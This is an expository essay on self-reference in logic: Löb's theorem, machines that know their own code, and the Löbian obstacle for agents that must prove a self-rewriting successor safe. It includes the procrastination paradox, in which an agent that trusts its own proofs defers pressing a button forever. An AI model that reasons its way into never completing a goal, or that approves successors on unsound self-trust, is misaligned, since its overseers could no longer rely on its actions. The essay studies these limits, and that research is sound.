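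Let W_n be the set of numbers that program n lists. William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that a machine whose knowledge obeys epistemic arithmetic cannot know its own code. Consider the numbers n for which the machine knows "n is not in W_n". The machine's program can be modified to list these numbers. Let e be the modified program. A machine that knows its own code can work out e, so it knows line 1 below:

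1. e is in W_e if and only if the machine knows "e is not in W_e".
2. If the machine knows "e is not in W_e", then e is not in W_e (factivity).
3. If e were in W_e, lines 1 and 2 would imply that it was not. So e is not in W_e.
4. The machine knows lines 1 and 2 and can follow the reasoning in line 3, so it knows "e is not in W_e".
5. By line 1, e is in W_e.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, even though K is an operator. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a shorter proof that explains why the operator no longer helps. If the machine knows that its own program has number c, it knows, for every sentence φ, that

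Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_c

The right-hand side is a formula of arithmetic about the number ⌜φ⌝, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. Learning its own code in effect gives the machine a knowledge predicate, and an argument like Montague's then leads to a contradiction.

Alexander points out that these proofs assume that the machine is truthful and that it knows it is. Line 4 depends on the second assumption, because the machine has to use line 2 in its own reasoning. If line 2 is true but unknown to the machine, the argument stops at line 3. Then e is not in W_e, but the machine does not know this.

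### Knowing that one is truthful

A designer who wants the machine to know that it is truthful must therefore keep it from knowing its code. Alexander, simplifying earlier work by Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Carlson, describes such a machine. Let Σ be PA plus the basic principles of knowledge, including factivity, and let Kφ be true exactly when φ is true and Σ implies φ. This definition is not circular, because φ contains one K fewer than Kφ. Factivity holds by definition, and Alexander checks that the other axioms hold too. Since all the axioms are true, everything Σ implies is true, so the condition that φ is true is redundant. The machine therefore knows exactly the consequences of Σ, which a program can list. It knows factivity because factivity is one of the axioms.

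Can such a machine at least know that it is a machine? Reinhardt conjectured that it could, and Carlson (2000), in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, proved it. The difference lies in the order of two symbols. For any formula φ(x), compare

∃e K ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

K ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

Under the first formula, there is a particular program that the machine knows to list the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x). Reinhardt showed that this version is contradictory. Under the second, the machine knows that some such program exists but need not know which one it is.

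With the second version, the machine can still carry out part of Reinhardt's argument. It can prove that some number e has the property in line 1 and is not in W_e. But line 4 requires it to know "e is not in W_e" for a specific number, and it cannot identify the number. It can even prove that there is a true sentence of this form that it does not know. Carlson's consistency proof is much harder than erasing every K. It divides knowledge into levels and then shows how to collapse them into one.

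Philosophers have used arguments of this kind to ask whether the human mind could be a machine. Gödel held that if a program produced everything the mind could prove in mathematics, the mind could never know with mathematical certainty that all of the program's output was correct. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose went further and argued that the mind is not a machine. Koellner replies that Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not establish this, and that Reinhardt's and Carlson's results show that no such argument can succeed in epistemic arithmetic, even with Tarski's truth predicate added.

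### Knowing which program one is

The alternative is to let the machine know its code but not that it is truthful. Alexander constructs such a machine with the recursion theorem:

1. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a theory with the axioms of PA, the basic principles of knowledge except factivity, and the axiom Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_n for every sentence φ. It also has an axiom Kψ for each of these axioms ψ.
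2. Let f(n) be a program that lists the codes of all the consequences of Σ(n). A computer can construct f(n) from n.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is a number n for which program n and program f(n) list the same codes. Fix this n.
4. Let the machine know the consequences of Σ(n) and nothing else.

For most numbers n, Σ(n) describes the machine incorrectly. If program n lists nothing, for example, then according to Σ(n) the machine knows nothing and also knows arithmetic, which is a contradiction. Step 3 chooses an n for which the description is correct. Program n then lists what the machine knows, so the axiom Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_n is true. The machine knows this axiom and therefore knows its own code.

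The machine is also truthful. Alexander checks that the other axioms of Σ(n) are true, and the consequences of true axioms are true. The machine cannot use this argument to learn that it is truthful, because the argument relies on a notion of truth for the machine's whole language, which by Tarski's theorem the language cannot define. Reinhardt's result rules out any other argument too, because the machine's knowledge would be contradictory if it included factivity.

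In this first version, K treats the sentence after it as an indivisible unit, so the language cannot properly express "the machine knows that x is not in W_x" for a variable x. Reinhardt's argument requires such formulas, and Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) extends the construction to cover them.

A Gödel machine has the exact text of its initial program, so it is in the same position as Alexander's second machine. If "knows" means "can prove", its theory, if consistent, cannot also prove that all its theorems are true. The optimality theorem requires the theory to be sound, so the designer has to establish soundness by reasoning outside the theory.

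These results concern idealised machines that eventually draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Koellner points out that most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. A real machine might stop before line 4 of Reinhardt's argument and never reach the contradiction, but this is a weak safeguard because the argument is only five lines long and a proof searcher could find it early.

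A machine can, however, know that other machines are truthful. Alexander describes groups in which every machine knows its own code and the codes of all the others. In a group of three, the third machine can know that the first two are truthful, and the second can know that the first is, but none of them knows this about itself. Such a group can also be infinite, provided that every chain in which each machine knows that the next is truthful comes to an end. If a chain never ends, no such group exists, at least when the machines also know some basic facts about computable ordinals (a way of counting beyond the finite numbers). An endless series of programs, each of which knows the codes of all the others and knows that all its successors are truthful, would form such a chain.

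## Why a theory cannot vouch for its own proofs

Gödel's sentence G is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence B that is provably equivalent to its own provability:

B ↔ □B

B is true if PA proves it and false if PA doesn't. Martin Löb showed that PA does prove B, although both possibilities look coherent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, this follows from the more general theorem that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it proves anyway, so the principle never helps PA prove anything new.

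### Three facts about provability

Löb's proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- D1: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ
- D2: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- D3: PA proves □φ → □□φ

D1 holds because even Q can check any particular proof of φ. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ by modus ponens gives a proof of ψ, and PA can describe this operation on codes. D3 is D1 formalized as a theorem of PA. It is the hardest to establish because PA must prove that the check would succeed for any proof of φ, without being given a particular one.

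D1 doesn't mean that PA proves φ → □φ for every φ. If PA is consistent, that implication is false for G, which is true but has no proof.

### Löb's theorem

Riebel (2023) introduces the idea in *The Undecidability of BB(748)* with a paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the Eiffel Tower is in Munich". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and its condition holds too, so the tower is in Munich. This shows that if the sentence is true, the tower is in Munich. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore the tower is in Munich.

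Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" and the Eiffel Tower with any sentence φ. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ρ that is equivalent to □ρ → φ, and PA can then prove each of these lines:

1. □φ → φ (the assumption)
2. ρ ↔ (□ρ → φ) (diagonal lemma)
3. □(ρ → (□ρ → φ)) (D1, from 2)
4. □ρ → □(□ρ → φ) (D2, from 3)
5. □ρ → (□□ρ → □φ) (D2, from 4)
6. □ρ → □□ρ (D3)
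7. □ρ → □φ (from 5 and 6)
8. □ρ → φ (from 7 and 1)
9. ρ (from 8 and 2)
10. □ρ (D1, from 9)
11. φ (from 8 and 10)

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ, including false ones. In the Eiffel Tower argument, the truth of the sentence directly implies that the tower is in Munich, but here the provability of ρ implies only that φ is provable (line 7). Deriving φ itself from its provability requires line 1.

Henkin's question now has a short answer. The equivalence B ↔ □B includes □B → B, so PA proves B.

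Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows almost as quickly. "PA is consistent" is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). Since PA refutes 0 = 1, it also proves that this sentence is equivalent to

□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1

If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is. The argument works for any theory that satisfies the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, including ZFC, the set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics.

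Löb's theorem applies to every sentence, not only to contradictions. For example, PA can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in PA, then it is true" only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture, even though the implication seems to be only a harmless remark about PA's reliability. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains how the implication can fail. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones. Such a number can pass PA's formal test for being the code of a proof, although the "proof" would have infinitely many steps. If a sentence φ has no ordinary proof in PA, then PA can't rule out that φ is false and that one of these extra numbers passes the test for a proof of φ. The self-hating theory, which includes the claim that PA is inconsistent, is an example.

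PA can prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The logic GL takes this formula and D2 as axioms and has a rule that corresponds to D1. It contains every general principle about provability that PA proves and that can be written using only □ and connectives such as "not" and "if". An algorithm can decide which principles belong to GL, so a program can check which of them it may use to reason about its own proofs, and □φ → φ isn't one of them.

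### A small machine that ZFC cannot settle

The second incompleteness theorem applies to some small programs. Stefan O'Rear built a Turing machine with two symbols and 748 states (internal conditions). When started on a blank tape, it searches the proofs of set theory for a contradiction and halts only if it finds one.

As Riebel describes it, the machine reads each natural number as a list of proof steps, and each step names an axiom or rule and what to put into it. The machine keeps the formulas proved so far in a stack. After every step, it checks whether the newest formula is v₀ ∈ v₀, which has the code 1 in O'Rear's numbering. A proof of that formula would show that every set is a member of itself, which set theory refutes. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the machine would eventually find such a proof if set theory were inconsistent.

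To save states, O'Rear left out two of ZFC's axioms, regularity and choice. This doesn't affect whether the machine halts because, as Ligocki and House explain, any contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one in the smaller theory. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that it does.

ZFC also can't prove the value of BB(748), the largest number of steps that any halting 748-state machine takes before it halts. If it could, simulating O'Rear's machine for that many steps would give a proof in ZFC that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent.

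*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented a machine with 7,910 states. O'Rear's machine had 748, and Riebel removed three of them. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four improvements between 11 and 21 October 2026, two of them made with the help of ChatGPT, reduced the number to 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, which has been formally verified in the proof checker Rocq. The smallest possible number is at least 6, because mathematicians have settled the behaviour of every machine with five states. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

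### An agent that has to approve its successor

Löb's theorem becomes a practical problem when a program acts on proofs and considers a successor that will do the same. Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with three parts. A fallback policy supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A suggester, which may be clever but nobody fully trusts, proposes an action and a proof in some theory T that the action is worth at least as much as the default. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is correct and the default action otherwise.

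The agent takes either the default action or one that T proves to be at least as good. The designer can therefore conclude that, if T is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback policy.

Now suppose the proposed action is to install a faster suggester, leaving the verifier and T unchanged. Doing nothing today is worth 0.5. Installing the new suggester today and doing nothing tomorrow is also worth 0.5. The successor will depart from doing nothing only if it has a proof that another action is worth at least 0.5. Installing the new suggester is obviously worth at least 0.5, so the agent should be able to prove it:

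1. The value of installing is the average, over everything the successor might observe tomorrow, of the value of what it then does.
2. If the successor did nothing in every case, that average would be 0.5.
3. In each case, the successor either does nothing or takes an action that T proves to be at least as good as doing nothing.
4. In each case, the successor's action is at least as good as doing nothing.
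5. So installing is worth at least 0.5.

The agent can prove lines 1 and 2 from its description of the environment, and line 3 by inspecting the successor's code. Line 5 follows from 1, 2 and 4. The trouble is the step from line 3 to line 4, which requires the principle

if T proves that action a is at least as good as doing nothing, then it is

for every action a that the successor might take. The designer could use this principle because the designer believes T is sound and was reasoning outside it. The agent has to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for an action only if T already proves that the action is at least as good as doing nothing. T would have to prove this even for actions that wreck the machine and are worth 0. In other words, it would have to prove that doing nothing is the worst possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, a name that comes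 from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

The agent can sometimes avoid this obstacle with a different proof. If tomorrow's observation can only be "red" or "green", the agent could run the new suggester on both in advance. Suppose that on "green" it returned an action and a thousand-line proof in T. The agent could copy those lines into its own proof and reach line 4 without any principle about what T proves. But it would have done all of its successor's thinking before the successor existed. A faster suggester is worth installing because the present agent can't do all that thinking itself. If the successor makes many decisions, the number of cases also soon becomes unmanageable.

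### Does a Gödel machine have the same problem?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that this obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose default action is to continue as a Gödel machine. If it considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory, it needs the step from line 3 to line 4, which Löb's theorem blocks as before.

The target theorem creates a further difficulty because it compares the rewrite with carrying on. The utility of carrying on depends on what the proof searcher will later accept. If the theory were inconsistent, the searcher could prove a target theorem for any program, and it might happen to do so for the best one. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, the machine has to rule out this possibility, but it can't do so by proving that its theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude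 that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than carrying on.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every rewrite. Suppose all reward comes from a lever that gives 1 unit per press, with at most one press per step, and that the machine has 1,000 steps left. It needs 5 steps to install a program that presses the lever at every step. It can check by calculation that its current program won't press the lever for the next 10 steps. The rewrite yields 995 units, while carrying on yields at most 990, whatever the searcher finds. The machine can prove this without settling whether its theory is consistent.

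A machine that runs for a short time in a predictable environment could also directly calculate the utility of carrying on, by working out everything the searcher would do. Fallenstein and Soares's argument applies when neither method works, because the rewards have no convenient upper limit and the future is too long to calculate. Unfortunately, those are the cases where the ability to reason about successors would be most useful.

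### The button that nobody presses

Adding the missing principle as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory T that extends ZFC and has the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves every φ, including false ones. Fallenstein and Soares give a simple example in which the same assumption also leads to bad decisions through reasoning that looks sensible.

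A program has the goal that a certain button gets pressed, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. Its default action is to press, and it waits only if it has a proof in T that waiting is just as good. Here is one:

1. If the program waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or wait again.
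2. If it presses, the button gets pressed.
3. If it waits, it has a proof in T that the button will still get pressed later.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so in this case too the button gets pressed.
5. So waiting now is just as good as pressing.

In the procrastination paradox, a program accepts a proof that it will press a button later, so it waits. At the next step it finds the same proof and waits again. This repeats forever, and the program never presses the button.

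None of the five lines mentions a contradiction in T, so a designer who checked the argument for obvious mistakes might well approve it. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a human version, in which a mathematician boasts that infinitely many people have proved a certain theorem. The mathematician's proof relies on the fact that an advisor proved it, the advisor's proof relies on another advisor's, and nobody has ever proved it any other way.

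If the program uses ZFC instead of T, line 4 is unavailable. The program finds no proof that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The obstacle that prevents useful rewrites therefore also prevents endless delay, and any way around the obstacle must not bring back the delay.

### Seven rewrites and then none

A theory can safely trust a weaker one, where trusting another theory on a sentence φ means proving "if the other theory proves φ, then φ". Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain of theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed. The chain starts with T₀, which is ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms that make T₁ trust T₀ on every sentence, T₂ is T₁ plus axioms that make T₂ trust T₁ on every sentence, and so on.

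An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor that uses T₆ will act well, because the step from line 3 to line 4 now requires T₇ to trust T₆, which it does. That successor can approve one that uses T₅ in the same way. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, which trusts none of the theories in the chain, so the argument no longer works.

Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays the end of the chain. With a million levels and one rewrite per second, the chain lasts about eleven and a half days. A theory that contains all the numbered ones would let the agent choose the length of the chain at its first rewrite, but the chain would still be finite. The successors also become weaker at each step, which seems perverse for a program that is supposed to be improving itself. T₇, for instance, can prove that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ itself can't.

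### Theories that trust the next one forever

The indices could instead increase, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂, and so on, so that an agent would never run out of successors. A natural definition is that Tₙ consists of PA plus the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Stiennon, in a note on work by Will Sawin, reports that this definition determines exactly one sequence of theories, although it looks circular because each theory depends on the next and there is no last one to start from. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, also by Stiennon, calls this kind of sequence a "waterfall".

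But a good definition doesn't guarantee consistent theories. With this definition, PA could prove a single sentence stating that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. An argument like Löb's then shows that T₀ is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a sequence of theories that avoids the contradiction, but the theories are unsound. The button example shows why any sequence like theirs must be unsound. If each theory trusted the next on every sentence, program n could wait, because program n + 1 would either press the button or have a proof that a later program would. Every program would have such a proof, so none would press the button, and the theories would have proved something false.

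Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, solves this by asking for less trust. Let ψ(n) be "n is not the code of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1". Then Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n. For any particular n, such as 85, PA can prove ψ(n) by checking that number, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent. So PA also can't prove the sentence that led to the contradiction, which was about the whole sequence.

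The proof that T₀ is consistent uses the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. Then ψ(n) is false and PA proves this, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ therefore amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ amounts to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

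If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, and from this ZFC would prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove that too, and would itself be inconsistent. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the one axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is true, and the theories are sound.

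### What this limited trust is good for

In Fallenstein's sequence, each theory Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, but only for statements that something never happens, or equivalently that every number passes some finite check. A false statement of this kind has a counterexample that refutes it, so a consistent theory cannot prove it. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and this argument can be formalized in Tₙ.

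A safety goal such as "the world is not destroyed" has the right form if a computer could, in principle, calculate whether it holds up to any given time. An agent with such a goal can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on indefinitely. "The button gets pressed at some time" has the wrong form because no finite amount of waiting refutes it. The agent therefore can't justify waiting by relying on its successor's proof that the button will get pressed.

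Statements comparing rewards can also have the right form. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count for less the later they arrive, with weights that have a finite sum. "Action a is worth at least as much as the default" is then equivalent to saying that, for all numbers k and m, the value of a over the first k steps, plus the most that could follow, is at least the value of the default over the first m steps. When these values are computable fractions, each case is a finite calculation. An agent using Tₙ can therefore trust a successor's proof that one action is at least as good as another.

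The discount also makes waiting worth less. If rewards lose half their value at each step, pressing the button now is worth 1 and pressing it at the next step is worth 1/2, so a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is at least as good.

A Gödel machine's original target theorem is slightly too strong here because it requires the rewrite to be strictly better. If a successor proves that one program is strictly better than another, Tₙ can conclude only that the first is no worse than the second. This is enough for Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which uses ≥ instead of >.

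Each theory in the sequence is still weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves everything Tₙ₊₁ does and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Fallenstein points out that the loss is less serious than in the chain of seven. Logicians commonly measure the strength of theories with ordinals, and a sequence of ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so by this measure the theories all have the same strength from some point on.

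The trust cannot be extended much further. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false claim of the form "this will eventually stop for good". No program can list an endless sequence of reasonably strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, investigate whether sequences with more complicated definitions can escape this known limit, and find that the answer depends partly on how the sequence is presented. Even a sequence that escaped it would be of little use to a series of programs that build one another, because no program could list it.

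### Avoiding the need for self-trust

Another response is to keep one part of the system fixed. A commenter on the post *seeking collaborators* suggests that research might do better to assume a "fixed meta level" above a system that can still become very powerful. In a system that acts on proofs, the verifier could be the fixed part. It could approve new code, such as a faster sorting routine or a better robot controller, by proving facts about that code directly, and it would never have to approve a new verifier.

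This would probably cover a large share of useful improvements. The difficulty returns when the new program itself acts on proofs, because the fixed verifier then has to show that those proofs lead to good actions. It can do so in general only if the new program uses a theory that the verifier's theory trusts.

Giving up the demand for proof is a more radical option. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would choose successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which these agents would do so if they maximise expected utility and choose a whole policy in advance instead of one action at a time. Probabilities don't automatically solve the problem of the button, though. Fallenstein and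 Soares report that one early probabilistic system could put off pressing it in almost the same way.

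## Weaker logics and bounded claims that allow self-verification

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence "PA is consistent". A theory can still prove something close to its own consistency if it assumes less arithmetic, or if the statement covers only particular proofs or proofs up to a given length.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Since 1993, the logician Dan Willard has published a series of theories that prove their own consistency. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes multiplication in these theories as a relation among three numbers, "x times y is z". No axiom or theorem guarantees that such a z exists for every x and y. Some versions do guarantee that any two numbers have a sum.

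This removes an assumption behind the second incompleteness theorem. The theorem's proof uses facts that the theory must prove about its own proofs, such as D2. The obvious way to prove D2 is to join two proofs end to end. In the base-53 coding, joining strings with codes x and y gives a string whose code is at least about x·y. A theory that can't prove that x·y exists can't show in this way that any two proofs can be joined.

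Willard's theories also restrict what counts as a proof, usually to semantic tableaux. To prove B from A and A → B, a tableau starts from A, A → B and ¬B, and splits A → B into its two possibilities, ¬A and B. The first contradicts A and the second contradicts ¬B, so B follows. Tableaux can prove everything that ordinary proofs can, but they can't prove a lemma once and reuse it. With lemmas, a proof can single out a smaller class of numbers in which products always exist, so the incompleteness theorem applies again. To prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, Willard's theories must also give up the guarantee that sums exist.

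The theory can prove its own consistency in one line, because the consistency statement is an axiom. It states that no tableau derives a contradiction from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding a similar axiom to PA would produce an inconsistent theory. Showing that the weaker theory stays consistent is harder, and Willard did this from outside the theory, assuming that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. The theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that it is reliable, since an inconsistent theory with the same axiom would also prove itself consistent.

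### What the weaker theory can prove about programs

A version with addition can name any particular number and check any particular finite run. It can also take as axioms all of PA's theorems of the form "this program never halts." Each of these theorems means that no number passes a certain check, so it doesn't require large numbers to exist.

The theory can't always prove that a program finishes on every input. One example is a program that writes out its input twice. The theory can confirm that this program finishes on any given input, but it can't prove that it always does. If the input has code x, the output has a code of at least about x², so a proof would in effect show that every number has a square, and therefore that any two numbers have a product. Addition alone can't establish this, because it can multiply a number only by a fixed factor, which lengthens a string by a fixed number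 of symbols.

Copying is a basic operation for a program that rewrites itself. On a machine with fixed memory, the theory's weakness may not matter much, because the theory can handle each size separately. But proving that a copying routine works for files of any length would require a stronger theory.

The consistency axiom is also less useful than it sounds. It covers only tableau proofs, and Schmidhuber's proof searcher uses modus ponens. Converting ordinary proofs into tableau proofs, which don't use lemmas, can make them longer by more than any fixed stack of exponentials, and the theory can't prove that numbers that large exist. Consistency also doesn't easily justify trusting a proof that something never happens. The usual argument joins that proof to a calculation that refutes the claim, but the theory can't join proofs in general.

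### Every finite fragment of PA

The logician Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA, without being weakened, proves the consistency of each of its finitely axiomatised fragments, such as Q plus a hundred cases of induction.

PA can prove that any proof of 0 = 1 from such a fragment can be converted into one whose formulas are all parts of the fragment's axioms or of 0 = 1. These formulas have a fixed maximum complexity, and PA has a truth predicate for sentences up to any fixed complexity. With that predicate, PA can prove the fragment consistent by the same argument that proves PA consistent in a theory with Tarski's truth predicate.

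The conversion matters because the truth predicate in a PA proof has to be fixed in advance. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) sketches the argument with a predicate that depends on the derivation. A single PA proof about all derivations can't vary the predicate this way, because each predicate is a different formula. If it could, PA could prove its own consistency by the same reasoning.

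A program can write out the consistency proof for any given finite fragment, and PA can prove that this program always succeeds. So PA proves that, for every finite fragment F, PA proves F consistent. But PA can't prove that every finite fragment is consistent. Since every PA proof uses only finitely many axioms, proving this would also prove that PA is consistent.

### Artemov's proof of consistency as a scheme

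Since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Sergei Artemov has argued that PA does prove its own consistency, if one states consistency as a scheme. The scheme has one sentence for each number n:

n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1

Each sentence is easy to prove by checking n. To prove the whole scheme, Artemov requires a selector, a program s that turns each n into a PA proof of the corresponding sentence, and a verifier, a single PA proof that the selector always works:

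∀x: s(x) is the code of a PA proof of "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1"

Given a derivation, Artemov's selector finds a limit on the complexity of its formulas and picks a truth predicate that covers them. It then constructs a proof that every line of the derivation is true, which means 0 = 1 can't be one of the lines. Because the selector produces a separate proof for each derivation, it can use a different truth predicate each time.

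Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that this is what David Hilbert meant by consistency when he called for consistency proofs in the 1920s. Hilbert cared about actual finite derivations. The usual sentence, ¬□(0 = 1), also covers the extra numbers that PA's axioms allow, which encode no real proof. Artemov thinks Gödel's theorem shows that PA can't rule out these extra numbers, and that it is a mistake to conclude further that PA can't prove its own consistency. He adds that mathematicians often prove schemes with selectors, for instance when they derive the "complete" form of induction separately for each formula.

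A much simpler selector poses a problem for this argument. Given n, it checks whether n is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as a proof of the required sentence. If so, it derives that sentence from the contradiction. PA can verify that this always works, and Grobner shows that the same method works for any theory, even an inconsistent one, that has a modest amount of arithmetic and mechanically recognisable axioms.

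Artemov excludes such selectors by requiring that a selector come from a genuine informal argument for consistency. Artemov points out that the orthodox view also depends on an informal judgment, because logicians reject contrived "consistency" sentences that PA can prove as not really expressing consistency. The reply is fair, but in making it Artemov concedes that the formal part of the proof establishes little by itself.

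*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that a theory T has a selector and verifier for the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, T only has to prove a trivial truth of logic.

W can be stronger than T, but it can't be T plus the axiom "T is consistent". If T had a selector and verifier for that theory, the theory would prove its own consistency. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) uses the method for PA plus a weakened consistency statement. Selectors are therefore useful for comparing theories, whether or not one accepts Artemov's reading of Hilbert.

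Artemov also concludes that the argument removes a supposed barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, which seems too optimistic. A program that already has a derivation can check whether its last line is 0 = 1. But to approve a successor, the program needs a claim about all the proofs the successor might find. PA proves that, for every derivation d, there is a PA proof that d does not end in 0 = 1. To conclude that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, PA would need the principle that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

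### No contradiction in fewer than n symbols

A program that runs for a limited time may only need to rule out contradictions with short proofs. Let Con(n) be the claim that a theory cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. If n is large enough, Con(n) makes short proofs about a limited run reliable, because a proof of a false claim about the run, combined with the calculation that refutes it, would prove a contradiction within n symbols.

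A consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every string, but this is hopeless in practice because Valmari's alphabet of 53 characters gives more than 10^172 strings of 100 characters. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether there are much shorter proofs, with lengths polynomial in n. Pudlák proved in the 1980s that there are for many theories, including PA and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), and he reviews the result in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

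The short proofs again use truth predicates. A proof with n symbols can't contain a formula longer than n symbols, so a truth predicate for formulas of up to n symbols is enough. Pudlák showed that the size of both the predicate and the proofs that it behaves properly can be kept polynomial in n.

Friedman also showed that every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0, although Con(n) itself takes only about log n symbols to write down. A fairly short argument leads from Con(n) to one of Parikh's sentences, which states that it has no proof of at most n symbols. That sentence has only longer proofs, so Con(n) can't have a very short one.

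A stronger theory can prove such bounded claims with much shorter proofs. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so to show that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to 10^100 symbols, it only has to substitute that number, which has 333 binary digits, into the general result. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves S consistent, S has no proofs of length polynomial in n that T is free of contradictions of up to n symbols. Proving this would also show that P and NP differ. If the conjecture is true, a program has no polynomial-length proofs that rule out contradictions of up to n symbols in a successor's theory when that theory proves the program's own theory consistent.

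### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Limiting the length of proofs lets PA prove individual statements of its own soundness, though this does not necessarily avoid Löb's theorem. For any particular φ and k, PA can prove □ₖφ → φ, where □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Either φ has such a proof, so PA proves φ, or it has none, and PA can confirm this by checking every string of at most k symbols.

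The difficulty returns when a single proof has to cover all k. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a formula p(k) and a computable function f that grows fast enough. If PA proves

∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k))

then there is some number K such that PA proves p(k) for all k > K. The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths:

1. Choose a function g that grows more slowly than f but faster than log k. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k).
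2. As in Löb's proof, □_{g(k)} ψ(k) implies that p(k) has a proof. For large k this proof fits within f(k) symbols, so by the assumption p(k) holds.
3. Lines 1 and 2 give a single proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k.
4. Substituting a particular k into that proof adds only about log k symbols. For large k the result is shorter than g(k), so □_{g(k)} ψ(k) holds.
5. By line 2, p(k) holds.

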